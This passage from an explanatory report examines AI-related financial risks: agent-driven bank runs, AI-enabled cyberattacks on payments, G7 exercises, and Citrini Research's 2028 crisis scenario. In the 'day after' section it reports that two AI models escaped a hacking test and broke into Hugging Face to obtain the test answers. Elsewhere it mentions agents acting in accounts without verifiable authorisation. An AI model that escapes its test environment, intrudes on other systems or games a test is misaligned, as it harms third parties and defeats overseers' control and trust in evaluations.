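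These numbers are invented, and Danielsson and Uthemann don't measure b, c or p for any real market. Their model also describes investors in general, many of them institutions, rather than households with a current account. In the formula, raising p, the human success rate, has the same effect as adding AI. A good banking app therefore makes a bank more fragile too, so some of this danger predates AI agents.

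### Agents that move cash for a better rate

In September 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, described a bank run that could happen without a rumour. Apollo's *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* considers AI agents such as Muse, which Meta had released earlier that month. These agents could soon move household cash automatically from current accounts, which pay 0.1% on average in the United States, to accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. If every household did this, Slok wrote, banks could lose much of the cheap money they lend.

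Customers have been able to move idle cash to accounts that pay more for years, but mostly haven't bothered. Ebrahim Poonawala, an analyst at Bank of America, saw a risk that AI agents would change this, because they can find the idle cash, compare rates and move the money themselves. Shares in JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo had fallen by about 3% in one day the week before, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *“智能体银行挤兑”要来了？* (2026). Those two banks and Bank of America hold about $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, according to a Financial Times figure cited in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). Paying 3.3% on all of it would cost them about $53 billion a year.

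This may not be a bank run. In *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking's cheapest money*, the newsletter writer Beliūnas (2026) points out that the customers want interest and are not acting out of fear, and that most of the cash stays in the banking system. He expects agents to threaten banks' profits long before their deposits. Apollo sells credit funds and other investments that compete with banks for savings, so it would benefit if people came to see bank deposits as a poor place for money.

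Lower profits still matter, because banks make long loans on the assumption that customers will leave their money alone. In *Tokenized deposits could affect bank liquidity, maturity transformation*, Levy and Ramaswamy, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, consider deposits in the form of digital tokens, which agents could move instantly between banks without the customer doing anything. They estimate that if deposits stayed in a bank for a tenth less time, American banks' capacity to carry long-term, fixed-rate assets would shrink by the equivalent of $580 billion in ten-year bonds, out of about $7 trillion. They take no view on whether people will adopt such tokens, but they cite research from Brazil, where a free instant-payment system called Pix has about 200 million users. The research found that banks whose customers used Pix heavily held more government bonds and lent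 less.

Withdrawals by agents seeking higher interest can also turn into a real run, even if nobody lies or panics. Suppose agents move 30 out of the bank that owes 100 because a rival pays more. The bank spends its 25 in cash and sells loans worth 7 to raise the other 5. It still has loans worth 78 against deposits of 70. A second group of agents, instructed to leave any bank that sells assets at a loss, then withdraws 20. Total withdrawals reach 50, more than the 48 the bank can survive, and it fails.

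In a speech on 16 November 2026, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that AI agents might react to a gap in interest rates or to signs of strain, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). He also said major banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without authorisation the bank could verify.

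For now, technical hurdles and depositors' inertia stand in the way of such a run, according to Crosman (2026) in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*. A day later, also in American Banker, Vigna (2026) wrote in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up* that Slok might be premature, but not by much. Mills (2026) reports in *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* that JPMorgan and other banks have started to block agents, and the banks tell customers never to share passwords with one. There are good security reasons for this, including the cyberattacks covered in the next section, but it also protects the banks' cheapest deposits. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, wants banks to let customers grant, limit and revoke an agent's access instead. If he gets his way, the technical hurdles will shrink, leaving inertia as the main obstacle.

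### Four defences against three runs

Governments already have four main defences against bank runs. How well they work depends on who is withdrawing and why.

| | Households believe a false rumour | Large depositors react within minutes | Agents look for better interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deposit insurance** | Strong, if people know about it | Weak above the limit | No help |
| **Withdrawal limits** | Work, but people can't pay bills | Work if they cover every route out | Slow the transfers |
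| **Central bank lending** | Strong | Strong, if arranged beforehand | Prevents failure, not the lost profit |
| **Rapid rebuttal** | Useful with independent backing | Useful only if the story is false and the answer is fast | No help |

Deposit insurance removes the reason to hurry, because an insured depositor gets paid even if the bank fails, but it has to be generous and well known. In 2007, British insurance covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000, and customers of the bank Northern Rock queued in the streets until the government guaranteed their deposits. The limit is now £120,000, which protects nearly every household but not a company with £5 million for next week's wages. Most of Silicon Valley Bank's customers were in that position, and the American government guaranteed all of their deposits as well. Insurance may even make things worse when agents are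 looking for interest, because if every bank is equally safe up to the limit, an agent has no reason to consider anything except the rate.

If a withdrawal limit allows the bank that owes 100 to pay out only 25 in the first week, the bank never has to sell a loan at a loss, and a depositor who understands this can safely wait. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, such a limit prevents the run completely if the bank knows how many people really need their money. If it doesn't, the limit also stops people from paying rent, and anyone who expects a limit next week has a reason to withdraw today.

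A delay might be a better limit for AI agents. In the example from Danielsson and Uthemann's model, slowing agents until they succeed only half the time, as humans do, returns the threshold to 0.30 whatever share of depositors use them. Barr favours related controls, including explicit consent for specific actions and technical limits on what agents can do, according to a Hong Kong news report, now財經's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026). Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that fixed rules will hold for long, because a capable AI may anticipate a trading halt and get around it through another market. Someone would also need the authority to impose a limit at nine in the evening.

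Central bank lending lets a bank borrow against its loans instead of selling them. The example bank needs 75 on top of its cash to repay every depositor. Its loans are worth 85, so it survives even a total run if the central bank lends at least 88% of their value. But this borrowing can take too long to arrange once a run has started. Silicon Valley Bank had not prepared enough collateral or tested its arrangements for borrowing from the Federal Reserve, and it couldn't fix that in a day. Asking for help can also cause a panic. The queues outside Northern Rock began after the BBC reported that the bank had asked the Bank of England for an emergency loan.

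Danielsson and Uthemann therefore propose lending that starts automatically. If AI systems can predict that the central bank will step in once prices have fallen by a certain amount, they gain nothing from a strategy that pays only if prices fall further. The objection is that automatic lending doesn't distinguish sound banks from bankrupt ones, so the public could end up lending to both. They also suggest that regulators use AI to query banks' AI systems about how they would respond to a planned intervention, then repeat the query with all the answers included. The Bank of England has run a similar exercise with people, but with only two rounds.

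Central bank lending helps less when agents have moved deposits to earn more interest. If the example bank replaces 30 of deposits at 0.1% with a central bank loan at 4%, it pays 1.2 a year in interest instead of 0.03. With only 10 of capital, it couldn't do that for many years and would have to offer savers a better rate or lend less.

Rapid rebuttal takes the fewest resources of any defence but is the least reliable. It would not have saved Silicon Valley Bank, because the bad news was true. Even when a rumour is false, the bank's own denial proves little, since a bank that is about to fail will also announce that it is sound. A statement from the central bank or the deposit insurer is worth more, especially if it includes something customers can check, such as the amount of insurance they have. But a rebuttal can also spread the rumour to people who had not heard it. In the fast run, the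 rebuttal has to reach AI systems within minutes, in a form that they can verify and a forger can't copy. The sensitivity to public signals that makes shared AI dangerous could then help, since a trusted denial would reach all the systems at once.

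## An AI-enabled cyberattack on the financial system

When a cyberattack stops card payments, customers find out for themselves at the till, so a central bank can't deny the problem as it could a false rumour. Officials have to admit the problem and at the same time persuade people that their money is safe.

Governments, banks and AI companies are preparing for an AI-enabled cyberattack on the financial system, and they fear much the same chain of events. It starts with a flaw in software that many firms share, or with a failure at a shared supplier. Several firms lose their systems at once and payments go missing. People lose confidence and withdraw money, until the authorities have to step in. Each step depends on the one before it, so defenders get several chances to stop the crisis.

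### The chain, and what would stop it

Advanced AI cuts the time and cost of finding and exploiting software flaws. According to the International Monetary Fund's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), this makes attackers more likely to find weaknesses in widely used systems and hit many institutions at once. The IMF's example was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. The model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser, even when a non-expert used it.

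The attack stops if the supplier fixes the flaw and its customers install the fix in time. Colliander (2026), in *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*, cites an October IMF finding that in more than 70% of cases in 2026, suppliers barely had time to close a flaw before attackers used it. That share was 20 percentage points higher than the year before. The figure seems to cover only flaws that attackers used, so it can't show how often a fix came early enough to prevent an attack.

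In May the IMF thought attackers were still held back by limited access to the most capable models and by the financial industry's use of closed, specialised software, which is harder to attack than open-source software. It expected both protections to weaken. George Franco, a retired US Army officer, wrote in *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that companies were already using freely downloadable Chinese models with abilities like those of Mythos. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before software is released. A US executive order of June 2026 put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for flaws and decides which to fix first.

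An outage can affect several firms without an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted services in many countries. More recently, a Google Cloud failure in London interrupted Revolut's app, card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals, along with services at several other financial firms. Both examples come from *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*, by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally.

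Firms can limit an outage by keeping systems separate. The IMF recommends controls that confine a breach to one part of a network. It considers them costly and complex but among the most effective measures available. Back-up systems also help if they are separate. The legal blog Regulation Tomorrow lists questions for firms to ask themselves, including whether their back-ups would still work if other firms needed the same provider. Suppose ten banks pay one company for emergency computing capacity, and it can support only two of them at a time. Each bank could pass a test of its own back-up, but if an outage hit all ten, eight would have none.

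If attackers damage the systems themselves, a firm may have to recover from "bare metal", which means reinstalling everything on empty machines and restoring the data from clean copies. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in October 2026 that banks can no longer assume their defences will withstand AI-driven attacks, according to Colliander. The Bank is working with them on recovery plans. Sweden's financial regulator surveyed 50 banks, insurers, payment companies and trading platforms and reported in May that it had found weaknesses in their continuity, crisis and recovery plans.

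Missed payments can spread to banks that nobody attacked. In a simple example, four banks, A, B, C and D, each hold 20 in cash. During the day each has to pay 20 to each of the other three, so it expects to pay out 60 and receive 60. An attack leaves A able to receive payments but not to send them. B, C and D happen to pay A first. A now holds all 80 of the cash in the system, so the other three cannot pay each other, even though nobody has lost any money.

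If B, C and D hear about the failure in time, they can hold back their payments to A and settle with each other as usual. If they hear too late, the central bank can lend 20 to B. B pays C, C pays D and D pays B. The same 20 then goes round in the other direction, which completes all the payments between the three.

If B doesn't know which banks the attack has hit, it waits for C to pay first, while C waits for D and D waits for B, so payments stop between three healthy banks. Danielsson lists uncertainty about payments, hoarding of cash and failed settlement as the ways a cyberattack deepens financial stress. Quickly publishing a reliable list of the affected firms could help as much as a loan. According to Franco, Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, was concerned in 2021 that markets could collapse if an attack stopped financial institutions from tracking payments.

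When a payment doesn't arrive, people normally blame a computer fault, but Danielsson argues that when markets are under stress they take it as evidence that the bank is insolvent. Officials could prevent this loss of confidence by saying which firms the attack has hit and showing that the records of customers' balances are intact. The bank may struggle to reassure customers by itself, because the app it normally uses to reach them is down.

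People can't withdraw money from a bank whose systems are down, so a run may begin at its competitors, or at the bank itself when it reopens, for the reasons given in the previous section. Deposit insurance helps less here than in a run started by a rumour, because a fully insured household still can't buy food if the shop's terminal rejects its card. Some cash at home, or a second account at a bank that uses different suppliers, would be more useful during the outage.

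The attackers can also damage the last barrier, official intervention. Central bank loans reach banks through payment and settlement systems. Danielsson points out that if those systems are down, emergency lending may not reach the banks that need it. A central bank that wants to rely on lending therefore needs a second way to deliver the money, and staff who have practised using it.

### The double coincidence

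Firms and payment system operators contain most attacks before they get far along this chain, so an attack can be expensive without threatening the financial system. The dangerous exception is an attack that hits when markets are already strained. Danielsson, who developed the idea with two colleagues in 2016, calls this the double coincidence. An attack that would only be costly on a calm day would have made the crisis worse on 1 October 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, or on 16 March 2020, when investors were rushing to turn assets into cash as Covid spread.

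The bank in the previous section that owes its depositors 100 could survive withdrawals of about 48 if buyers paid 70% of the value of its loans. In a strained market they might pay only 60%, which would lower the limit to 40. An attack that frightened customers into withdrawing 45 would therefore make the bank fail only in the strained market. Help would also arrive more slowly there, because officials and the bank's own crisis team would already be in emergency meetings about funding.

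Danielsson therefore considers it a mistake to rate cyber threats by severity alone. Each attack a bank absorbs is evidence that it can handle attacks of that size, but only under similar conditions. A regulator could have good reason to be confident after a long record of contained attacks and still be wrong about the next one.

AI makes attacks cheaper and therefore more frequent, so one is more likely to hit when markets are already strained, even if no single attack becomes more powerful. Suppose markets are strained on 10 of the 250 trading days in a year. A serious attack on a random trading day then has a 4% chance of falling on one of those 10. The chance that at least one attack does so is about 15% with four attacks a year and 56% with twenty.

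These numbers are invented, and a skilled attacker wouldn't choose the day at random. Anyone can see signs of strain such as volatile prices and heavy use of central bank lending, and a hostile state can wait for them. Danielsson warns that it might even create the strain by spreading a false report about one bank or disabling a smaller one before the main attack. But somebody may fix the flaw while the attacker waits, and this becomes more likely as more people use AI to check software.

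In August 2026, Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB, warned the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors in a letter that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and cost of cyberattacks enough to undermine confidence in the whole financial system. According to the summary by the FSB (2026), he also warned that fragile government debt markets, weaknesses in private lending and high asset prices left markets vulnerable to a disorderly fall that could spread across borders. The press release from the FSB (2026) adds that investors were borrowing more to buy bonds and shares, which could amplify a fall.

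Bailey's letter asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2026) and to be able to recover from bare metal. This is harder than preparing for an outage at a single bank. A bank that fails alone can send customers to a competitor's cash machines, borrow from other banks and call its software supplier for help. In the situation Bailey described, the competitors may also be offline and many other banks may need the supplier's help at the same time.

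### How far the PHP emergency got

The first part of the chain happened in October 2026, when security researchers found major flaws in PHP, a programming language used by millions of websites. Mills counts this among the most consequential cybersecurity discoveries yet made with AI, and quotes an Anthropic security employee who expected things to get a lot worse before they got better.

The chain of events did not seem to have reached the banks by 23 October. According to Mills, large American banks said that day that they had seen no evidence of a hack affecting customers' money or accounts. Security researchers had found the flaw, which helps because they can warn the developers instead of exploiting it. Events had not yet tested the later steps in the chain, from missed payments to official intervention.

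Banks are less free than most website owners to go offline while they wait for a fix to such a flaw. A news site can do so for a day without much harm. If ten banks shut down their online services for a day to install a fix, their customers would miss payments just as they would in an attack, and some would suspect that the banks were hiding something worse. A bank would therefore need a way to install urgent fixes while payments continue, or an agreement with its regulator on how to announce a shutdown.

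An attack can also do serious harm without starting the chain. Attacks on large South Korean banks, including Shinhan and KB Kookmin, exposed the personal data of at least 140,000 people, and the hackers reportedly used advanced AI tools, according to Colliander. The victims are at risk of fraud, but stealing customers' records doesn't stop their payments.

### What the G7 has rehearsed

In October 2026, the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed in Bangkok to hold tabletop exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks. Satsuki Katayama, Japan's finance minister, announced the decision on 16 October. Colliander, citing Reuters, reports that the exercises will test how financial authorities respond to simulated attacks. Officials will use the results to check their procedures and revise their crisis handbooks. Private financial institutions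 may take part, depending on the scenario.

Officials had not announced a date for an exercise by the next day, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). If they have held one since, they have not publicised it widely. The best guide to such an exercise is therefore the work of the G7 Cyber Expert Group, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the financial sector and was running exercises before the Bangkok agreement.

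In 2024 the group simulated a large attack on financial firms and market infrastructure in every G7 country at once. Participants included 23 authorities and some private companies, according to Banque de France's *G7 Cyber Expert Group conducts cross-border coordination exercise*. On 18 May 2026 the group held another exercise, which also simulated an attack across all seven countries. Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities took part. The U.S. Treasury (2026) says they tested improvements to incident response, recovery and crisis communication identified in earlier exercises and workshops. The group has also adopted a long-term plan for more frequent exercises.

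The May exercise addressed an important part of the chain, because uncertainty about payments would get worse if seven countries announced different lists of affected banks. The Treasury called the exercise a success in its announcement but didn't name any procedure that failed or was changed afterwards. It has good reason not to reveal weak points to attackers, but without those details the public can't tell whether the exercise found and repaired a serious fault or found nothing.

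Political attention grew quickly in 2026. In September 2025, the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) was still encouraging countries to monitor AI and work with companies and universities on its risks. On 7 April 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, the heads of American banks met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Powell at short notice, according to Franco. In May, Japan set up a working group of 36 public and private organisations, including large banks, internet banks and the Bank of Japan, according to *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats* (Okasaka, 2026). A week later, the G7 finance ministers agreed in Paris to share more information about frontier models such as Mythos, according to the *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama* (Japan's FSA, 2026). In June, the G7's leaders called for regulators, banks and technology companies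 to coordinate and gave their finance ministers the job of examining AI's risks to finance, according to *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (MLex, 2026).

How much the Bangkok exercises can reveal will depend on who takes part and what market conditions they assume. Banks may join, but the shared flaw or failed supplier that starts the crisis may be at a cloud or software company. If that company doesn't take part, someone has to guess how soon it could restore service, and the rest of the exercise depends on that guess. With one extra afternoon, the organisers could also run the same attack twice, once on a quiet day and once in a week when bond prices are falling and two banks have already asked for emergency loans. If the response works only on the quiet day, they will have found the double coincidence of a cyberattack and a market already under stress.

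### Two plans for the day after

Large American banks are preparing for the "day after" an AI catastrophe. (RAND uses the same phrase for a method of running exercises, described in a later section.) The banks helped to test Mythos early on, and Mills reports that they have since worked on plans to protect accounts, reassure customers and keep operating through a large attack. Providers of critical infrastructure in the United States have to do such planning, so the plans are only weak evidence that banks think an attack is close.

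Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately working through how the public and politicians would respond to a catastrophe. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson said its teams discuss a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises and don't treat any of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

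The executives consider two ways the attack could start. Somebody might misuse a publicly available model, or a group of AI agents might escape from a company's own test environment. According to Danielsson, the second happened on a smaller scale in July 2026, when two OpenAI models got out of a test of their hacking skills and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. An AI company could therefore be the source of the attack as well as the supplier of the attacker's tools.

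According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The planners assume that Democrats would try to shut down AI quickly after a disaster but would struggle, because the economy depends heavily on building AI data centres and anyone can already download models capable of harm. The executives don't expect regulation to pass before a catastrophe, but they want to influence the laws politicians would turn to afterwards. This preparation is useful if Congress would otherwise rush a bad law, but it also serves the companies' interests, much as Shell's scenarios once served Shell's.

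Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months, or between April and October 2027. This is close to a forecast, but nobody can score it fairly until those people define "major". Some of them might already count the South Korean thefts.

Restoring a payment system would require different preparation than planning for Congress. A bank would want to know whether an AI company could identify and block the accounts behind an attack, how quickly it would share its findings, and whom to call at night. OpenAI's exercises may cover these questions, but its statement doesn't mention them.

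The political response could also make the operational problem worse. Some members of both parties support a bill that would require a kill switch for advanced AI, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off every system. The IMF notes that banks increasingly use AI to detect intrusions and prevent fraud. A government order for AI companies to switch off their models during an attack might stop some attackers, but those with downloaded models could carry on while banks lost part of their defence. Someone would have to decide within hours whether to exempt banks. Mills found it unclear how far the federal government has planned for a crisis that combines operational disruption with a political backlash.

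## Citrini Research's story of an economic crisis in 2028

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) describes an American economy that collapses because AI works as well as its makers promised. Citrini, a small firm that sells investment research, published the story on 22 February 2026 as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. By then, unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. Citrini called the memo "a scenario, not a prediction". The idea came from its co-author, the investor Alap Shah.

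### From cheap software to lost jobs

The chain of events begins with AI coding agents that can copy the main functions of business software in weeks. Customers threaten to replace their software this way, and one large company gets a 30% discount on its renewal. In October 2026, the software company ServiceNow reports slower growth and cuts 15% of its staff. It charges for each employee who uses its product, so a customer that cuts 15% of its workforce also cancels 15% of its licences. ServiceNow spends the savings from its own cuts on more AI, as do other struggling companies.

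By early 2027, ordinary people have agents that shop for them. The agents check dozens of delivery apps, compare insurers every year and avoid the 2–3% fee on card payments by using stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. This hurts companies such as DoorDash and American Express that relied on customers' habits.

Layoffs spread to most kinds of office work. One product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up earning $45,000 driving for Uber, and newcomers like her push down other drivers' pay. Professionals who still have jobs save more in case they lose them. Companies respond to weaker sales by cutting more staff and buying more AI, and by the second quarter of 2027 the economy is in recession.

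Citrini's own figures don't quite explain the fall in spending. In its scenario, a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending (spending on things people could do without) by 3–4%. But white-collar workers account for about 75% of that spending, so if 2% of them stopped all of theirs, the total would fall by only 1.5%. Either the layoffs hit mainly the best paid, or the people who keep their jobs cut their own discretionary spending by 2–3.5%. In the second case, fear of losing a job reduces spending at least as much as the layoffs do.

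### From software loans to mortgages

The recession becomes a financial crisis through private credit, loans that investment funds make directly to companies. Many of these loans paid for takeovers of software companies. In September 2027 Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, breaks the terms of its $5 billion loan, and the loan's value falls to 58 cents on the dollar. The funds should be able to wait for a recovery, because their investors can't withdraw early. But much of the money is households' retirement savings, invested through life insurers that the fund managers own. Regulators tell the insurers to hold more capital against such loans, the insurers can't raise it on good terms, and markets crash in November 2027.

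The managers in the story report that 7–13% of their assets are in software. If all of those software assets fell to 58 cents on the dollar, the managers would lose about 3–5.5% of their total assets. An insurer with the same exposure and capital equal to 8% of its assets (an invented figure) would survive but could lose two-thirds of its capital. A regulator could repeat this calculation with each insurer's real holdings.

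The last part of the story is about mortgages. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes, and lenders assumed that borrowers would keep roughly the same income for decades. By June 2028 house prices in San Francisco are 11% lower than a year earlier. Lenders have some protection because the borrowers in the story put down 20%. After an 11% fall, a $1 million house bought with an $800,000 loan is worth $890,000, so an owner who can no longer pay can usually sell it and repay the bank. Citrini leaves the mortgage crisis as a danger for later in 2028, when it could deepen the fall in shares to 57%.

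### Where the lost wages go

In one of Citrini's examples, a company cuts its wage bill from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Of the $30 million that workers lose, AI suppliers receive $15 million, and the company keeps the other $15 million or passes it on in lower prices. All of the money therefore still goes to someone, although the story uses the phrase "Ghost GDP" for output that never circulates through the real economy.

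Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, objected in a rebuttal two days after publication that lower prices leave customers with more to spend, and that owners can spend or reinvest their profits. It argued that if measured output rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too. Pierre Yared, a White House economist, also said the story contradicted basic accounting and called it "science fiction", according to *The Ghost That Wrote Itself* (Sharks, 2026).

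The accounting rules out Ghost GDP but not the recession, since output in the story falls in 2027. The outcome depends on whether the people who receive the $30 million spend as much of it as the workers would have. Suppose the workers would have spent $27 million. If the new recipients spend only $18 million and nobody borrows and invests the rest, demand falls by $9 million.

Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, sees no reason to expect such a fall and can't think of a case where technology caused an economic crisis by disrupting an industry. He allows one exception, which is that losers who are deep in debt may cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He sees no evidence of this, but the story is full of indebted losers, from software companies to homeowners, so this exception is the story's best defence. Citrini would still have to show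 that the debts are large enough to have this effect. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, complains that nobody can tell what the authors assume without an explicit model.

Fortune (2026) partly defended the story by citing the "Engels' pause" of the early Industrial Revolution, when British output grew while wages stagnated. This supports the story's claims about wages, but it is a poor precedent for a crash because output kept growing.

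### How fast companies could replace people

Citadel Securities also expects companies to adopt AI much more slowly. New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users gain less. In February 2026, American unemployment was 4.28%, job adverts for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier, and the share of people using AI daily at work was fairly stable. These figures are weak evidence against a crisis that becomes visible only in late 2026, because the slow start of an S-curve looks the same whether or not a steep rise follows.

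The cost of computing could do more to slow automation. If companies tried to automate most office work at once, computing would become scarce and expensive, and they would keep people wherever people were cheaper. How much this would help differs greatly between Citrini's two examples. In one, an AI agent does the work of the $180,000 manager for $200 a month. She cost $15,000 a month, so the price of AI could rise 75-fold before she was cheaper. In the other, the company spends an extra $15 million on AI to save $30 million in wages, so it would save nothing if the price of AI doubled.

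Citadel Securities overstates its case when it says a lasting slump would require AI to replace nearly all labour. White-collar workers hold half of all jobs in the story. For unemployment to rise from 4.28% to 10.2%, about one in eight of them would have to lose their job and find no other. More than that would lose their jobs, since many of the displaced find worse work and don't count as unemployed, but still far fewer than all of them. In a television interview, Shah described a milder case in which companies cut 5% of white-collar workers, according to Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026). By the same arithmetic, that would raise unemployment to about 6.7%.

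### What the government could do about it

In the last part of the story, Citrini Research (2026) argues that the usual remedies would fail. A central bank can cut interest rates and buy bad debt, but neither makes the manager's skills scarce again. Federal revenue is 12% below official projections just as more people need help, and Congress can't agree on payments to displaced workers.

The critics answer that a government can replace lost spending even if it can't restore lost careers. Citadel Securities expects democracies to do so, and Smith thinks policymakers know how to deal with such a crash. Citrini's own scenario supports them. The interest rate on ten-year government bonds falls from 4.3% to 3.2%, so borrowing is cheap, and productivity is booming, so extra spending is less likely to cause inflation. The depth of the crisis therefore depends on Congress failing to act for about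 a year, and economic analysis can't settle whether it would.

Paying for such support over decades would be harder. At the Council on Foreign Relations event *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?*, a speaker said economic growth would have to exceed 4% a year to change the path of American debt, and didn't expect AI to produce that much growth.

### Monday, 23 February

On the first trading day after publication, the S&P 500 fell by 1.04%, according to Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil*. Shares in many companies named in the story fell much further. American Express lost 7.2%. The Edge Singapore reported that DoorDash and the investment firms KKR and Blackstone lost at least 6%, and Visa, Mastercard and Uber at least 4%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market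 dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

Investors had other reasons to sell that day. President Trump had threatened to raise global tariffs to 15%, and tensions with Iran were growing. IBM fell by 13% after Anthropic said its coding agent could modernise COBOL, an old programming language used mainly on IBM computers. By the middle of the month, software shares had already fallen 27% since October, according to *Friday the 13th brings global selloff in stocks and gold* (Edwards, 2026). The timing is also odd, because the story was public on Sunday, yet the S&P 500 opened almost flat on Monday and briefly rose, as *Mr. Market’s Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026) noted. By Tuesday morning, share futures had steadied.

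The story therefore probably explains only part of a 1% fall in the index. There is better evidence that it lowered the share prices of the companies it named. Smith thinks analysts who follow Visa and Mastercard had probably already considered AI, and suspects that traders panicked together and sold the shares the story mentioned. DoorDash fell about 5.5 percentage points more than the index, which is a rough upper limit for the story's effect on it. But Citrini had picked companies that investors could already see were exposed to AI, so a fairer test would compare each one with a similar company that the story left out.

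Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, said he wouldn't have made the report free if he had known shares would react, according to Oninvest. He described the report as a starting point for investors who were already worried. His description is a fair account of the sell-off, but it doesn't answer the economists' objections.

### Scenarios that change what they describe

A story about a market crash can lead its readers to sell shares. In Citrini's scenario, falling share prices also cause layoffs, because boards whose shares have dropped by 40–60% cut staff and buy AI. If the scenario itself drives those shares down, it makes boards slightly more likely to do what it describes. A one-day fall is much too small to matter, but a long decline could also make it harder for software companies to refinance their loans.

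A scenario can also prompt policies that prevent the crisis it describes. Shah used the attention the story received to call for a tax on windfall gains from AI. If Congress passed one and no crisis came, it would be hard to tell whether the tax had prevented it or the story had been wrong.

The reaction came even though Citrini said at the start that it was writing a scenario and reminded readers at the end that it was still February 2026. In between, it described invented losses at real companies, with dates, and attributed made-up headlines to Bloomberg and Reuters. Krugman compares the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which also included reminders that it was fiction but frightened listeners who were already uneasy about the Depression and the threat of war. Citrini later said it had received death threats after publishing hypothetical scenarios.

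A finance ministry that published such a story could do more harm, because investors would wonder what officials knew. If the story named a real bank, it might start a run. If the ministry kept the exercise secret, it would lose the kind of public criticism that Citrini received within days. A better compromise would be to publish the assumptions and calculations but use fictional companies.

### How the real 2026 compares

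The story's opening resembles what happened. AI was putting pressure on software companies' prices by early 2026, according to Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend*. Profits were strong, as in the story. By late July, American companies' second-quarter earnings had beaten expectations by 17% overall, according to Citi's *Weekly Bulletin* (2026). Meta released its Muse agents in September, a few months before consumer agents become commonplace in Citrini's story.

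In Citrini's story, the first wave of layoffs begins in early 2026, but in March Smith saw no detectable harm from AI to the American job market. Strong profits without mass layoffs fit the critics' view at least as well as Citrini's.

In the story, the S&P 500 is also close to 8,000 and job openings are below 5.5 million in October 2026. Neither would be good evidence of a coming crisis, because an ordinary boom with cautious hiring could produce both. Citrini places the recession, the loan defaults and the crash in 2027, so events in 2026 can't settle the part that economists dispute. An earlier sign would be well-paid people with secure jobs starting to spend less, which happens in the story by February 2027.

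### What a finance ministry could test

The product manager's case shows a gap in unemployment insurance. Ordinary benefits would stop or shrink once she started driving, even though her income had fallen by three-quarters. A ministry could test wage insurance, which pays part of the difference between the old wage and the new one. Covering half of her loss would cost $67,500 a year, or $67.5 billion for a million people like her. Wage insurance on that scale is expensive, but it might also reassure people who still have jobs and are cutting their spending out of fear.

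The right mortgage relief depends on how long the loss of income lasts. Suppose her monthly mortgage payment is $4,500. Her new pay is $3,750 a month before tax, so she can't afford the payment even if she buys nothing else. A six-month payment holiday would be enough for someone who then found a similar job. If her income never recovers, the holiday only adds to her debt, and she needs a smaller loan or time to sell the house. The ministry should run both versions, because it won't know at first which one it faces.

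Taxes that depend on wages are the third thing to test. If the government collects 25% of wages, a hypothetical rate, it loses $7.5 million when the company in Citrini's example cuts its wage bill by $30 million. It would have to tax the company's $20 million AI bill at 37.5% to recover all of that. The company would still pay less than if it had kept its staff, so the tax might not stop automation. But it would give the company a reason to buy its AI from a country without such a tax.

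Citrini wrote no second ending in which Congress acts quickly. A ministry could add one by keeping the same layoffs and starting payments to households within three months. If the recession then turned out to be mild, the ministry would know to prepare the payment system in advance.

The story also barely covers countries that buy AI from abroad. India appears briefly, when its software exporters lose contracts and the rupee falls by 18%. A European finance ministry would face the same tax problem as Britain does in the Transformation Economy scenario, with few data centres of its own to tax.

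## Courts that stop working

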